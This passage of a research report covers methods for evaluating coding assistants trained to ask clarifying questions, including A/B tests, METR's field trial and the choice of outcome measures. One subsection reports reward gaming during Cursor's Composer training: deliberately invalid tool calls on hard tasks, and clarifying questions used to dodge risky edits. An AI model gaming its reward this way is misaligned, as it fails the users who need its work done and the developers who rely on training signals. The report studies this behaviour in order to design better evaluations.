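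Training plausibly caused this preference, because both sets of questions came from the same base model. But the model was trained to imitate single questions and was never rewarded for the code at the end of a conversation. The students also read requests written by another language model and had no program of their own to finish, so they could judge whether a question looked useful but not whether answering it was worth the interruption.

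### Do short tasks exaggerate the benefit?

These experiments all used short, self-contained tasks, which arguably suit language models unusually well. Programmers also have more to gain from help with code they have never seen than with code they wrote. Peng and colleagues caution that they studied a standardized task, not collaboration on a large project. The task can even determine whether models save time. In the experiment by Mozannar and colleagues, models reduced the time people spent on data manipulation by 26.3% but increased the time they spent on algorithmic problems by 11.4%.

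The reply is that only fixed tasks let researchers watch many people face the same ambiguity and know how it should be resolved. In the guest-list task, they can count how many people in each group get a program that handles capitals correctly, and trace each success to a question, a lucky guess or the participant's first request. On programmers' own projects, no two people face the same ambiguity, and nobody can be sure what an unasked question would have revealed.

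The objection is strongest when a study compares an assistant with no assistant. If both arms have one, a task that is easy for language models helps both, and some of the exaggeration cancels out. Distortions that specifically affect questions do not cancel out, and they can favour either assistant. Paid participants with nothing else to do may answer more patiently than a busy developer would, which favours the assistant that asks. Unfamiliar tasks favour the other assistant, because participants have far less useful information to give than developers working on their own projects. Researchers can reduce the first distortion by giving participants a second paid job, so that answering a question takes time away from it.

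## Live A/B tests in editors and agent platforms

A live A/B test compares two assistants while developers work on their own projects. The company changes only the model behind its editor or agent platform. When a developer sends a request, the software randomly sends it to either the collaboratively trained assistant or its comparator. It then records what she replies, which edits she keeps and whether she comes back.

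The method suits a comparison of two assistants because both groups have a working tool with the same name and interface. Developers also bring their own goals, so researchers don't have to assign them. But because researchers don't know those goals, they can't write hidden tests for them and have to rely on proxy outcomes such as star ratings or surviving edits, some of which are much more trustworthy than others.

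Companies mostly run these tests to decide what to release. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes tests lasting 5 to 14 days that compare a candidate model and its editor settings with those in production. To isolate the effect of collaborative training, a company would also have to train and deploy a second model purely as a control.

### Conversation, task, developer or team

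The software can assign each conversation, task, developer or team to an arm. Larger units give less precise results but reduce contamination, which occurs when the treatment in one arm affects results in the other.

| Unit assigned at random | Precision | What can still leak between arms |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Highest, because the same developer uses both assistants | Habits, and unfinished work that passes from one assistant to the other |
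| Task | Nearly as high | Habits |
| Developer | Much lower, because developers differ | Prompts and code that colleagues share |
| Team | Lowest | Little, unless teams work on the same code |

Assigning each conversation separately carries the same risk as a crossover study. A developer who has answered one assistant's questions may write fuller requests to the other, which shrinks the measured difference. She may also abandon one conversation and open another, where the second assistant has to start from the first one's half-finished code. Assigning whole tasks prevents the second problem, provided the software can recognize that two conversations belong to the same task.

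The loss of precision can be severe. If $n$ conversations come in groups of $m$, and two conversations from the same group have outcomes with a correlation of $\rho$, then assigning whole groups makes them worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent conversations. Take an invented company where 1,000 developers, in teams of ten, each hold 20 conversations. Assigned one by one, the 20,000 conversations count in full. If $\rho$ is 0.2 within a developer, assigning developers leaves the equivalent of about 4,200. If it is 0.06 within a team, assigning teams leaves about 1,500. An analyst who assigned developers but treated all 20,000 conversations as independent would report intervals less than half as wide as they should be. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* guards against this by calculating most measures per user.

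Assigning whole teams suits introducing a tool better than comparing two. DX's *Copilot's impact on productivity* summarizes a study in which one company gave some teams Copilot six weeks before others. For an assistant that asks questions, assigning individual developers is probably the best compromise, because the habits a person forms with one assistant don't carry over to the other arm. A company that has already assigned by conversation can analyze each developer's first conversation separately, since no earlier conversation in the test could have influenced it.

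### Fifteen thousand users of OpenHands

*How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2026) describes a large A/B test on OpenHands, the open-source agent platform. About 15,000 people used it for their own programming in more than 36,000 sessions, and the researchers assigned each conversation a version of the agent. They compared three language models, an agent that showed its plan with one that didn't, and two settings for the agent's memory.

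Each time the agent finished a request, the chat window showed the user a prompt to rate the work from one to five stars. The researchers averaged the ratings within each session. Users rated only about 5% of sessions, and these 1,747 sessions had a mean rating of 4.07 stars.

To get more out of so few ratings, they built a method called PULSE around prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique that combines a small number of real measurements with many predicted ones. They trained a model to predict a session's rating from 15 features, such as the user's tone, the number of messages she sent, signs that the agent had misunderstood her, and whether the session included saving code to the shared repository. For one version $c$ of the agent, with $n_c$ rated sessions and $N_c$ unrated ones, the estimated average rating is

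$$\hat{\mu}_c = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i=1}^{n_c} Y_i + \lambda_c\left(\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{j=1}^{N_c} f(\tilde{X}_j) - \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i=1}^{n_c} f(X_i)\right)$$

Here $Y_i$ is a real rating, $f(X_i)$ is the model's prediction for a rated session and $f(\tilde{X}_j)$ is its prediction for an unrated one. The first term is the average of the ratings. The bracket compares the predictions for unrated and rated sessions, and corrects the average if the rated sessions are unusually good or bad. Suppose the ratings average 4.0, while the model predicts an average of 4.1 for the rated sessions and 3.9 for the rest. The rated sessions look slightly better than usual, so with $\lambda_c = 0.5$ the estimate falls to 3.9. The weight $\lambda_c$ is larger when the predictions track real ratings well, and when it is zero the predictions have no effect. If the model always predicts half a star too much,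 the error cancels inside the bracket.

The effect of a change is the difference between two such estimates. Chen and colleagues report these effects on satisfaction, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Change to the agent | Ratings alone (%) | With predictions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| claude-3.7-sonnet to claude-sonnet-4 | 3.9 (−4.0 to 11.8) | 5.0 (2.0 to 8.1) |
| claude-sonnet-4 to gpt-5 | −7.5 (−13.6 to −1.3) | −6.9 (−11.6 to −2.1) |
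| Plan hidden to plan shown | 5.3 (−0.3 to 10.9) | 3.1 (1.4 to 4.9) |
| Memory setting | 3.2 (−4.7 to 11.0) | 5.8 (−1.6 to 13.2) |

Predictions narrowed the intervals by 39.5% on average. The most striking change was in the first row, from [−3.95%, 11.78%], which is compatible with no difference, to [1.99%, 8.06%].

### An interval that looks too narrow

That improvement is hard to reconcile with the quality of the predictions. If predictions and ratings have a correlation of $r$, then with the best possible weight the new interval is

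$$\sqrt{1 - \frac{r^2 N_c}{n_c + N_c}}$$

times as wide as the old one. The best prediction model, a random forest (an average of many decision trees), reached a correlation of 0.29 on sessions held out of its training. With 20 unrated sessions for each rated one, the interval should narrow by about 4%, but it narrowed by 61.5%, which would require a correlation of about 0.95. A simpler model, logistic regression, had a correlation of 0.24 and narrowed the same interval by 3.6%, close to what the formula predicts.

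Chen and colleagues attribute the variation to how well the model explains the sessions in each test. A more likely reason is that the forest predicted ratings for sessions it had been trained on. Random forests fit their training data very closely, which would make the correction appear far more precise than it is. If the true narrowing was 4%, the first interval would still run from about −2.5% to 12.6%, and the evidence for showing plans would be similarly uncertain. The ratings alone support the preference for claude-sonnet-4 over gpt-5, even without the correction.

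The technique is still useful for testing collaborative training if researchers train the prediction model on other sessions. It is unlikely to make up for a shortage of ratings unless the model's predictions become much better.

### Better on benchmarks, lower in ratings

The result for gpt-5 matters for Premise 3, that passing tests stands in for what programmers want. Chen and colleagues matched seven kinds of task to seven coding benchmarks. gpt-5 scored higher than claude-sonnet-4 on six of the benchmarks, but users rated claude-sonnet-4 higher overall and on four of the seven kinds of task. For writing programs from scratch, gpt-5 scored 19.0% higher on the benchmark, but users rated it 17.9% lower. For vague bug reports, where the benchmark has a simulated user, it scored 15.8% higher and users rated it 6.1% lower. Each kind of task had few rated sessions, so these individual figures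 are rough.

The paper reports a negative correlation between the two models' benchmark and rating differences, but gives it as −0.11 in the text and −0.18 in the table. The seven pairs in the table give about +0.30. With seven pairs, a correlation weaker than about 0.75 in either direction could plausibly be due to chance, so none of these values is good evidence of a relationship. The data support the weaker claim that a lead on benchmarks did not bring higher ratings.

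The study also shows that behaviour in logs can mislead. A language model read the users' messages for evidence that the agent had misunderstood them, and found it in 27.7% of sessions with claude-sonnet-4 and 18.0% with gpt-5, the less popular model. But gpt-5's users wrote fewer messages per session (13.5, compared with 19.2 for claude-sonnet-4) and pushed code to the shared repository in fewer sessions (45%, compared with 61%). Chen and colleagues think they often gave up early, and a user who leaves without complaining provides no evidence of a misunderstanding.

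Users chose whether to rate their sessions, and those who did had written more messages than those who didn't. Prediction-powered inference assumes that rated and unrated sessions come from the same population, and it can only partly correct for this difference. If one assistant makes conversations shorter, it may also change who rates it. Assistants that ask questions tend to make conversations longer, so they could attract more ratings from patient users. Only 12.75% of the people who rated did so in more than one session, so the study measures first impressions better than the experience of regular users. Developers also give the star rating when the agent stops, before they have had to maintain the code.

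### What Cursor, GitHub and Google report

Companies have far more data than this but publish less of it. Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in agent and trains its own model, Composer, for it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports an A/B test of an updated Composer 1.5 in which 2.28% more of the agent's edits persisted in the codebase, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency was 10.3% lower. These are Cursor's own figures, published without sample sizes or confidence intervals. The faster replies may account for some of the drop in dissatisfaction.

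In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe two measures Cursor uses in A/B tests of its agent. One is the fraction of the agent's changes that remain after fixed intervals. The other is user satisfaction, which a language model judges from the user's next message. Moving on to another feature counts as a sign of satisfaction, and pasting in an error report as a sign of dissatisfaction. Cursor also dropped a more expensive model for summarizing long conversations after an A/B test showed that it made a negligible difference.

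Live tests often show small average effects, partly because a new feature can't help with most requests. Jain reports in *Improving agent with semantic search* that more of the code Cursor's agent wrote was kept when the agent had a tool that searches a codebase by meaning. AI Engineer, a conference organizer, puts the gain at 2.6% in codebases of at least 1,000 files, and notes that the overall averages include many requests for which the tool is of little use. Averaging would also dilute the effect of clarifying questions. If they raise success by 20 points on the one request in ten that is ambiguous, and do nothing elsewhere, the average gain is 2 points. Detecting a 2-point gain takes about 100 times as many conversations as detecting a 20-point gain. Analysing only the ambiguous requests would therefore cut the traffic needed by a factor of ten, even though only a tenth of conversations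 would count. Researchers have to classify requests by the opening message alone, because everything after it depends on the assistant.

Editors also offer suggestions without being asked, and here companies have published larger changes. Cursor's version is called Tab. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, report that a new model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. GitHub gives A/B results for three 2025 releases of a similar feature in Copilot. Multiplying the two published changes, and assuming that the acceptance rate is a share of the suggestions shown, gives the change in the number of suggestions accepted:

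| New model | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Suggestions accepted (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |
| Cursor Tab | −21% | +28% | +1% |

In the last three rows, developers accepted about as many suggestions as before and dealt with fewer unwanted ones. This is a useful improvement, but a smaller one than "28% higher acceptance" might suggest. GitHub's *The road to better completions* warns that optimizing for acceptance can favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub therefore also tracks how many accepted characters developers keep from its code-completion model, and reports that this number rose by 20%.

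Between the May and November releases, GitHub tested nearly thirty candidates and found none good enough to replace the May model. Testing many candidates also raises the risk of a false positive. If a company ran A/B tests on thirty candidates that were no better than its current model, using the usual 5% threshold, there would be about a 53% chance that at least one would look significantly better. A second test with new users would catch most of these false positives.

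Google ran the published test closest in design to a comparison of training methods. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) describes a blind, randomized A/B test in September 2025 between Gemini and a version fine-tuned for the company's software work. Developers mostly used the models through agents that edit several files and correct their own work using test results. The fine-tuned version reduced the demands on developers' time and attention and increased their engagement. Because both versions started from the same family of models, the test isolates the effect of fine-tuning much better than a comparison of Copilot releases does. But the fine-tuning specialized the model for a company's code, and the control had no such training, so the result cannot show what conversations with simulated developers would add.

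Some live comparisons are not A/B tests. *Smart Paste* (2025), on a Google tool that adjusts code after a developer pastes it, reports that 58% of the characters the tool adds remain after 30 minutes, compared with 54% for ordinary code completion. Developers use the two tools in different situations, which may explain the difference. Smart Paste's own acceptance rate varied between editors, at 49% in one for database queries and 35% in one for notebooks. *Mellum* (2025), on JetBrains' code-completion model, reports that in live use, completion produced a larger share of the code in the editor with the company's cloud model than with much smaller models running on users' own machines. Unless users were randomly assigned to a version, this gap could also come from differences between the users.

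### Training on real users instead of simulated ones

Cursor uses its live traffic for training as well as for tests. Jackson and colleagues argue that simulation works well for the computer an agent runs on but badly for the person directing it. They say that models imitating users unavoidably introduce error, and that training on real users removes this source of error. Their system deploys a version of the Composer model in the product, collects billions of tokens of interaction, turns users' reactions into rewards and updates the model. The new version goes live after a check against the company's benchmarks. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

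If this approach works, training no longer depends on premise 1, because no simulated developer stands in for a real one. But there are still good reasons to keep using simulation. First, Jackson and colleagues say that the live signal is noisy and needs large batches, which rules out any group without a popular product. Tab alone handles over 400 million requests a day. Second, live training raises privacy concerns, because the signal comes from people's work, which may include code that belongs to their employer. Even in the OpenHands study, where users had agreed to statistical data collection, Chen and colleagues could not release the code.

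The third problem is that an undertrained model would make its mistakes on real developers. It has to ask some useless questions to learn which ones are useless, and these waste the time of developers with deadlines. A simulator can also go through the same conversation several times, while a real developer answers only once. CollabLLM's training continues the conversation three times from the same reply, and InfoPO runs five conversations on the same problem, so both can compare the results of different choices.

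Cursor uses both simulation and real users. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on coding tasks in environments built to resemble real sessions as closely as possible. Real users then correct what the simulation got wrong, once the model is already competent. Li and colleagues likewise found that simulated data followed by real data worked best with editor traces.

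Continuous training complicates an A/B test because, if one arm's model changes every five hours, the result is an average over many assistants. Researchers testing collaborative training should freeze both models for the whole test.

### Learning to ask instead of edit

A model can still exploit its reward when the users are real. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases. In one, Composer deliberately made invalid tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because the training system discarded those examples instead of penalizing them. In the other, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. The share of replies with edits started to fall sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

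The arithmetic is easiest to see in Tab, where the same incentive is intended. In the simplified version that Jackson and colleagues give, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, a suggestion is worth

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model should stay silent whenever $p$ is below 0.25. Silence is a good response there, because the developer just keeps typing. If the reward for an agent's edits has the same form, a question takes the place of silence, and it earns the same zero whether or not the answer is any use. After the user has answered, the agent can avoid the edit again by asking something else.

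A terminal reward of 1 for working code and 0 for anything else doesn't give the assistant an incentive to withhold code, because wrong code and no code earn the same reward. That incentive appears when wrong code scores lower than no code, which is a natural choice for a product where bad edits annoy people.

This episode shows that a rise in questions after training is not evidence of better collaboration, and that a common live measure could reward the wrong assistant. Suppose three assistants each receive 100 requests from developers, 70 easy and 30 hard. All three edit directly on the easy requests, and developers keep 90% of those edits. On the hard requests, the first assistant guesses, and developers keep 40% of its edits. The second asks needless questions until developers give up. The third asks one useful question before editing, and developers keep 70% of its edits.

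| Assistant | Edits made | Edits kept | Kept per edit made (%) | Kept per request (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 100 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Asks needlessly | 70 | 63 | 90 | 63 |
| Asks usefully | 100 | 84 | 84 | 84 |

The evasive assistant ranks first when measured per edit but last when measured per request. An A/B test of a question-asking assistant therefore has to count every request assigned to each arm, including those that never led to an edit. Composer's 2.28% figure is hard to interpret because the published results don't include the number of edits each version made.

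Before users try a model, companies can also test whether it asks needless questions. Cursor has separate evaluations for how a model handles ambiguous prompts and for whether it edits code when the user only wanted an answer. A test of collaborative training also needs to include clear requests for code changes and count any question the model asks in response as a mistake.

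## Randomized field trials on developers' own work

Live A/B tests rely on proxy outcomes because researchers don't know what each developer set out to do. In a randomized field trial, developers can list their tasks first. The researchers then randomly assign each task to a condition and measure how long it takes to finish. METR's 2025 trial is a good model. It compared working with AI tools to working without them, but a few changes would turn it into a test of collaborative training.

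### Sixteen developers and 246 issues

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

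Each developer listed real issues from the project, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and split larger ones into pieces of up to two hours. The developer forecast how long each issue would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then determined whether AI was allowed. Developers could not use generative AI on issues where it was disallowed. On the others they could use any tool or none, and most used Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Developers did the issues in any order, usually recorded their screens, sent the code to the project for review, and reported how long they had actively worked on each issue before and after the review. They completed 136 issues with AI allowed and 110 with it disallowed.

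Listing the issues before randomization keeps the amount of work roughly fixed. If the researchers had counted lines of code instead, AI could have raised the count just by writing more verbose code.

### The regression behind the 19%

Write $T_i$ for the time that issue $i$ took and $F_i$ for the developer's forecast of the time without AI. Let $A_i$ be 1 if the coin flip allowed AI and 0 if it didn't. Becker and colleagues fitted the model

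$$\log T_i = \alpha + \beta A_i + \delta \log F_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the other terms leave unexplained. The coefficient $\beta$ is the average difference in log time between issues with and without AI that had the same forecast. The percentage change in time is then

$$S = e^{\beta} - 1$$

Logarithms suit this kind of data because they measure delays in proportion to task length and keep a few very long issues from dominating the result.

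Developers took an estimated 19% longer when they could use AI ($S = 19\%$, $\beta \approx 0.17$), although they believed it had made them faster. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39%, so the true slowdown could be very small or large.

By chance, the issues with AI allowed were somewhat harder. Developers forecast that they would take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the others. A simple ratio of average times therefore shows a 34% slowdown, while the regression, which compares issues with similar forecasts, shows 19%. Adjusting for the forecasts introduces no bias, because developers made them before they knew whether AI would be allowed. It also makes the estimate more precise. Forecasts and actual times had a correlation of about 0.6, and if the correlation between their logarithms is similar, the adjustment improves precision about as much as adding 50% more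 issues.

The interval treats the 246 issues as independent, although they came from only 16 developers, so it understates the uncertainty about how other developers would fare. Three-quarters of these 16 developers were slower with AI.

### Dropped issues, broken rules and timekeeping

A trial like this can give biased results if developers avoid some issues after learning which condition each was assigned. In Becker and colleagues' trial, developers failed to finish seven issues without AI and six with it, and those who finished everything still showed a 21% slowdown with AI. Developers also deliberately dropped another 24 issues, most often because they were too hard. If AI had let them finish hard issues they would otherwise have abandoned, the issues completed with AI would have been harder on average, making AI appear to slow developers down more than it did. The researchers reviewed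 the dropped issues by hand, asked the developers about them, and found no connection between dropping an issue and its assigned condition.

The screen recordings showed whether developers followed the rules. Developers used AI in 3 of the 54 labelled recordings where it was forbidden, and did not use it in 16.4% of those where it was allowed. The recordings also confirmed the times developers reported, since the slowdown on the same set of issues was 25% by recording length and 24% by self-report.

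Nobody had reviewed 27 of the issues by the end of the study, so the researchers filled in the missing post-review time with the average for each condition. They then tried extreme assumptions, adding an hour for the unreviewed issues in one condition and nothing in the other. The slowdown stayed between 14% and 23%.

### Why AI might have slowed them down

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes and found evidence for five of them:

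- Developers were too optimistic about AI, which may have led them to use it when it didn't help.
- They knew their projects so well that they had little need of help.
- The projects were large and complex, and developers reported that AI did worse in such code.
- The tools were unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output.
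- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the project.

The evidence was mixed or missing for nine others. Developers may have overused AI because they were in a study, or let their tasks grow. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast time when they had AI, but the difference could have been due to chance. Waiting for the AI took about 4% of their time. The other six were the choice of tasks, the order in which developers did them, a preference for easier work over faster work, poorer first drafts, a lack of skill with the tools, and running the models in ways that limited their performance.

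Becker and colleagues considered six causes unlikely: an unfamiliar editor, rule-breaking, dropped issues, the measure of time, the choice of statistical model and outdated AI models. They caution that the study was too small to compare subgroups reliably. Nobody randomized the suspected causes either, so they are better treated as hypotheses than as an explanation.

The last of the five likely causes, missing unwritten knowledge, is the most relevant to collaborative training because an assistant can sometimes get that knowledge by asking for it. One developer said the model lacked the context to see that a particular line of code handled an odd case of backwards compatibility. He might have supplied that context in answer to a good question, though he added that such things are very hard to convey to a model.

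An assistant could avoid other failures by reading the existing code more carefully, without asking the developer more questions. One participant maintains jsdom, which reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript, and worked on 19 tasks for the trial over about a month of weekends. He found that Cursor's agent repeatedly wrote tests that ignored the project's conventions, even with many examples in neighbouring folders. Asking him about those conventions would have wasted his time, because the files already showed them. He also found repetitive tasks more engaging with AI, but didn't think they went faster. One AI-assisted task took him over four hours instead of the 30 minutes he had forecast. That task alone is little evidence that AI slowed him down, since he also misjudged tasks without AI, and only the average over many issues can separate the effect of AI from bad forecasts.

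The trial compared working with AI tools from early 2025 to working without AI. It did not vary how any model was trained, so the 19% slowdown is not evidence for or against training with simulated developers. The result is also a poor guide to current tools. METR thinks AI probably helped developers more by early 2026, but its follow-up could not measure the change reliably because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

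### Company trials that randomize access

Companies usually randomize people or teams instead of tasks, giving some of them access to a tool before the rest. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed three such trials of GitHub Copilot from 2022 and 2023. Its main outcome was the number of pull requests (proposed sets of changes to a codebase) each developer completed per week.

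| Company | Developers enrolled | Effect of using Copilot on pull requests (%) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,746 | 27.4 | 12.9 |
| Accenture | 320 | 17.9 | 18.7 |
| Unnamed electronics manufacturer | 3,054 | 54.0 | 42.6 |
| Combined | 4,867 after exclusions | 26.1 | 10.3 |

Only Microsoft's result is distinguishable from zero on its own. The combined figure weights each trial by its precision, which gives Microsoft about 64% of the weight and the manufacturer only 6%, even though the manufacturer had more developers. The manufacturer's teams all received access within about six weeks of one another, which left little time to compare developers who had it with those who didn't. The 95% interval for the combined figure runs from about 6% to 46%. Cui and colleagues also describe a second Accenture trial, which the company abandoned after layoffs affected 42% of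 the participants. Including it lowers the combined estimate to 21.3%.

More pull requests may not mean more work done, since developers can split the same job into smaller pieces. Cui and colleagues argue that pull request size tends to be stable within an organization. At Microsoft, reviewers approved a larger share of Copilot users' requests, which suggests that quality did not fall. At Accenture, however, Copilot users compiled their code much more often, and a smaller share of those attempts succeeded.

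### When people don't use what they are offered

Developers who are given access to an assistant may not use it. In the first two weeks of the Microsoft trial, only 8.5% of the developers with access signed up. After two reminder emails in February 2023, the figure rose to 42.5%. Comparing everyone who was offered the tool with everyone who wasn't gives the intention-to-treat effect. According to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), this effect is typically smaller than the effect on people who use the tool, because people who never adopt the tool dilute it.

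An invented example shows how to recover the effect on those who do. Suppose a company offers an assistant to half its developers, chosen at random, and 40% of them adopt it. These are the average pull requests per month:

| Group | People who adopt if offered (40%) | Everyone else (60%) | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not offered the assistant | 13 | 8 | 10.0 |
| Offered the assistant | 15 | 8 | 10.8 |

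Comparing adopters with non-adopters in the second row suggests a gain of 7 pull requests. But 5 of those reflect the fact that adopters were more productive to begin with. The researchers can't see this directly, because nobody knows which people in the first row would have adopted the assistant. They can see the two group averages, which differ by 0.8. If the offer matters only because it leads people to use the assistant, the whole 0.8 must come from the 40% who did. The gain per adopter is therefore

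$$\frac{10.8 - 10.0}{0.40 - 0} = 2$$

This is called an instrumental-variable estimate because it uses the random offer as an instrument for studying the effect of use. The zero in the denominator is the share of people who used the assistant without an offer. Cui and colleagues also adjusted for differences between developers and between weeks, and gave more weight to periods when adoption differed most between the groups.

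The estimate applies only to people who adopt the tool because of the offer. People who don't adopt it despite the offer might gain more or less. Low adoption also makes the estimate imprecise, because dividing by 0.4 multiplies both the effect and its random error by 2.5. This helps explain why the intervals were so wide even with thousands of developers.

### Set tasks and company targets

Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, also randomized people, but gave all 96 Google engineers the same task in unfamiliar code, which makes the study closer to a laboratory study than to a trial on developers' own work. Engineers took 96 minutes on average with three AI features and 114 without. After adjusting for differences between the engineers, Paradis and colleagues estimate a 21% reduction in time, with an interval from a 40% reduction to a 3% increase.

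This result doesn't contradict METR's, because the engineers were new to the code and METR's developers were experts in theirs. Cui and colleagues' results are even harder to compare with METR's, because they measure output rather than time. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) found 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes in the literature, but a typical study used only five.

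Some more recent company data comes from outside randomized trials. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a software company with several hundred engineers, whose technology chief told them in June 2025 to double productivity within a year by adopting AI. He chose merged pull requests per engineer as the measure. Engineers who know that managers are counting pull requests have a reason to submit more of them, with or without AI. The company's records also don't show which model each developer used, so researchers cannot use them to compare how much different assistants helped.

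### Replacing the no-AI arm with a second assistant

To test collaborative training, researchers can keep most of METR's design but give developers an assistant for every issue. Each issue would be randomly assigned either the collaboratively trained model or the same base model given an equal amount of single-turn training.

1. Developers list issues from their own projects and forecast how long each will take with an assistant. They also rate how much of the necessary information is missing from the written description, so that researchers can later check whether the trained assistant helps most on vague issues.
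2. The software randomly assigns each issue to one of the two assistants and keeps the assignment secret. All requests about an issue go to the same assistant, including any changes after review.
3. Both assistants appear under the same name in the same editor, with the same tools and similar response times.
4. Developers work as usual and agree not to use other AI tools. Screen recordings show how well they keep to this.
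5. The project's usual reviewers decide whether to accept the code, without knowing which assistant the developer had.
6. Researchers record all the time spent on the issue, including reading and answering questions.

The descriptions in the first step should stay short, so that developers don't end up with a full specification to paste into the chat.

The analysis needs only one change. If $C_i$ is 1 for issues with the collaboratively trained assistant and 0 for the others, the model becomes

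$$\log T_i = \alpha + \beta C_i + \delta \log F_i + \varepsilon_i$$

and $e^{\beta} - 1$ is the percentage change in time due to collaborative training.

### What the new design gains

The clearest improvement over METR's trial is masking. METR's developers always knew whether they could use AI, and some used a different editor when they couldn't. Developers in the new trial may recognize an assistant by its questions, but not before it replies, so they can't save their best hours for the assistant they prefer or drop an issue because they dislike its assignment.

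Hiding which assistant developers have been assigned also helps researchers handle issues on which developers never use it. If those make up 16% of the total, a 10% time reduction on the rest becomes about 8.4% overall. In METR's trial, the researchers couldn't exclude such issues because they couldn't identify the matching ones in the no-AI arm. With two masked assistants, the decision to send a first message can't depend on the assignment, so researchers can analyse only the issues where developers sent one. They still have to count any issue that a developer abandons after the first reply, since the assistant's questions may have led the developer to abandon it.

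The trial also tests two premises in the argument for collaborative training under realistic conditions. The code has to satisfy a project's reviewers as well as its unit tests, and the recorded time includes the time spent on every question. Recruitment should be easier too, because no one has to work without AI.

### What it can no longer show

A trial that compares only the two assistants can't show whether either is worth using. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an issue takes 100 minutes without AI, 125 with the single-turn model and 115 with the collaboratively trained one. The trial would correctly show that collaborative training cut the time by 8%, even though developers would have been faster without AI. Adding a no-AI arm would reveal this, but it would bring back the recruitment problem, and developers would know which issues were in that arm.

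The difference between two versions of the same model will probably be smaller than the difference between AI and no AI, so the trial needs many more issues than METR's 246. Developers' habits can carry over from one assistant to the other, as in a crossover study.

Measuring time has also become harder since METR's first trial. Some developers in its follow-up worked on something else while an agent was running and found it difficult to report how long each task had taken. The problem is worse when the assistant asks questions. If it asks a question two minutes after the developer has turned to another issue, it may wait half an hour for an answer that takes her 20 seconds to write. Researchers therefore need to record both her working time and the delay to the result.

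## What to measure, and why developers' own estimates mislead

A developer who answers an assistant's questions may get better code and still lose time, so whether the assistant helped her depends on which outcome researchers measure. Premises 3 and 4 both depend on this choice, because one equates passing tests with what programmers want and the other compares the gain with the time the questions take.

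### One task, six outcomes

Suppose a developer has to add a feature that lets a web shop's customers download their orders as a spreadsheet. The collaboratively trained assistant asks her four good questions: whether to include refunded orders, which time zone to use, who may download the file, and what to do about customers with thousands of orders. Answering takes her twelve minutes, and the code passes all ten hidden tests.

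The single-turn model asks nothing. It wrongly includes refunded orders and passes nine tests. A colleague notices the mistake during review and sends the code back. The correction takes nine minutes of the developer's time and five of the reviewer's, and the second review happens the next day. With either assistant, she also spends ten minutes checking the first version. These are the results, with all figures invented:

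| Outcome | How researchers can measure it | Four questions | No questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct code | Hidden tests passed by the first version | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Time to an acceptable result | Time from starting the task to a reviewer's approval | Same day | Next day |
| Attention | The developer's own working time | 22 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Quality after review | Independent ratings of the approved code | Good | Good |
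| Later maintenance | Repairs over the following months | None | One, when a very large download fails |
| Understanding | Whether she can explain the program's rules without looking at the code | Explains all four | Explains the one she corrected |

The questions improve four outcomes and take three minutes of attention. They don't change quality after review, because the reviewer repaired the only fault anybody noticed. Researchers would record only a twelve-minute loss if they stopped timing at the first version, but a two-minute saving if they added the reviewer's time to the developer's.

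Even that small saving depends on the single-turn model making a mistake. A returned change takes 14 minutes of the two people's time, so spending 12 minutes on questions saves working time only if more than 86% of the changes written without them would be returned. Otherwise, the questions have to be justified by the shorter delay, easier maintenance or better understanding.

Measuring six outcomes raises the risk of a false positive, just as testing many candidate models does, so researchers should choose a main outcome in advance. Time to an acceptable result, recorded alongside attention, is probably the best choice because it includes time spent on questions, corrections and review. The standard for "acceptable" has to be the same for both assistants. In METR's follow-up trial, some developers said the quality of their finished work, or how many tests and how much documentation they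 wrote, depended on whether they had AI.

Maintenance is the hardest outcome to measure because it takes months to appear. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) counts later commits (saved sets of changes) to the file that a pull request changed most, over the 90 days after the project merged it. Some files change often no matter who wrote them, but random assignment would balance this between groups. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) warns that measurement choices like these can change the conclusion about how well agents' code lasts. A more direct method is to have other developers extend the code. *Echoes of AI* did this in a controlled experiment and, as *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* notes, did not find that code written with AI was harder to maintain.

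### Code that passes its tests and still isn't good enough

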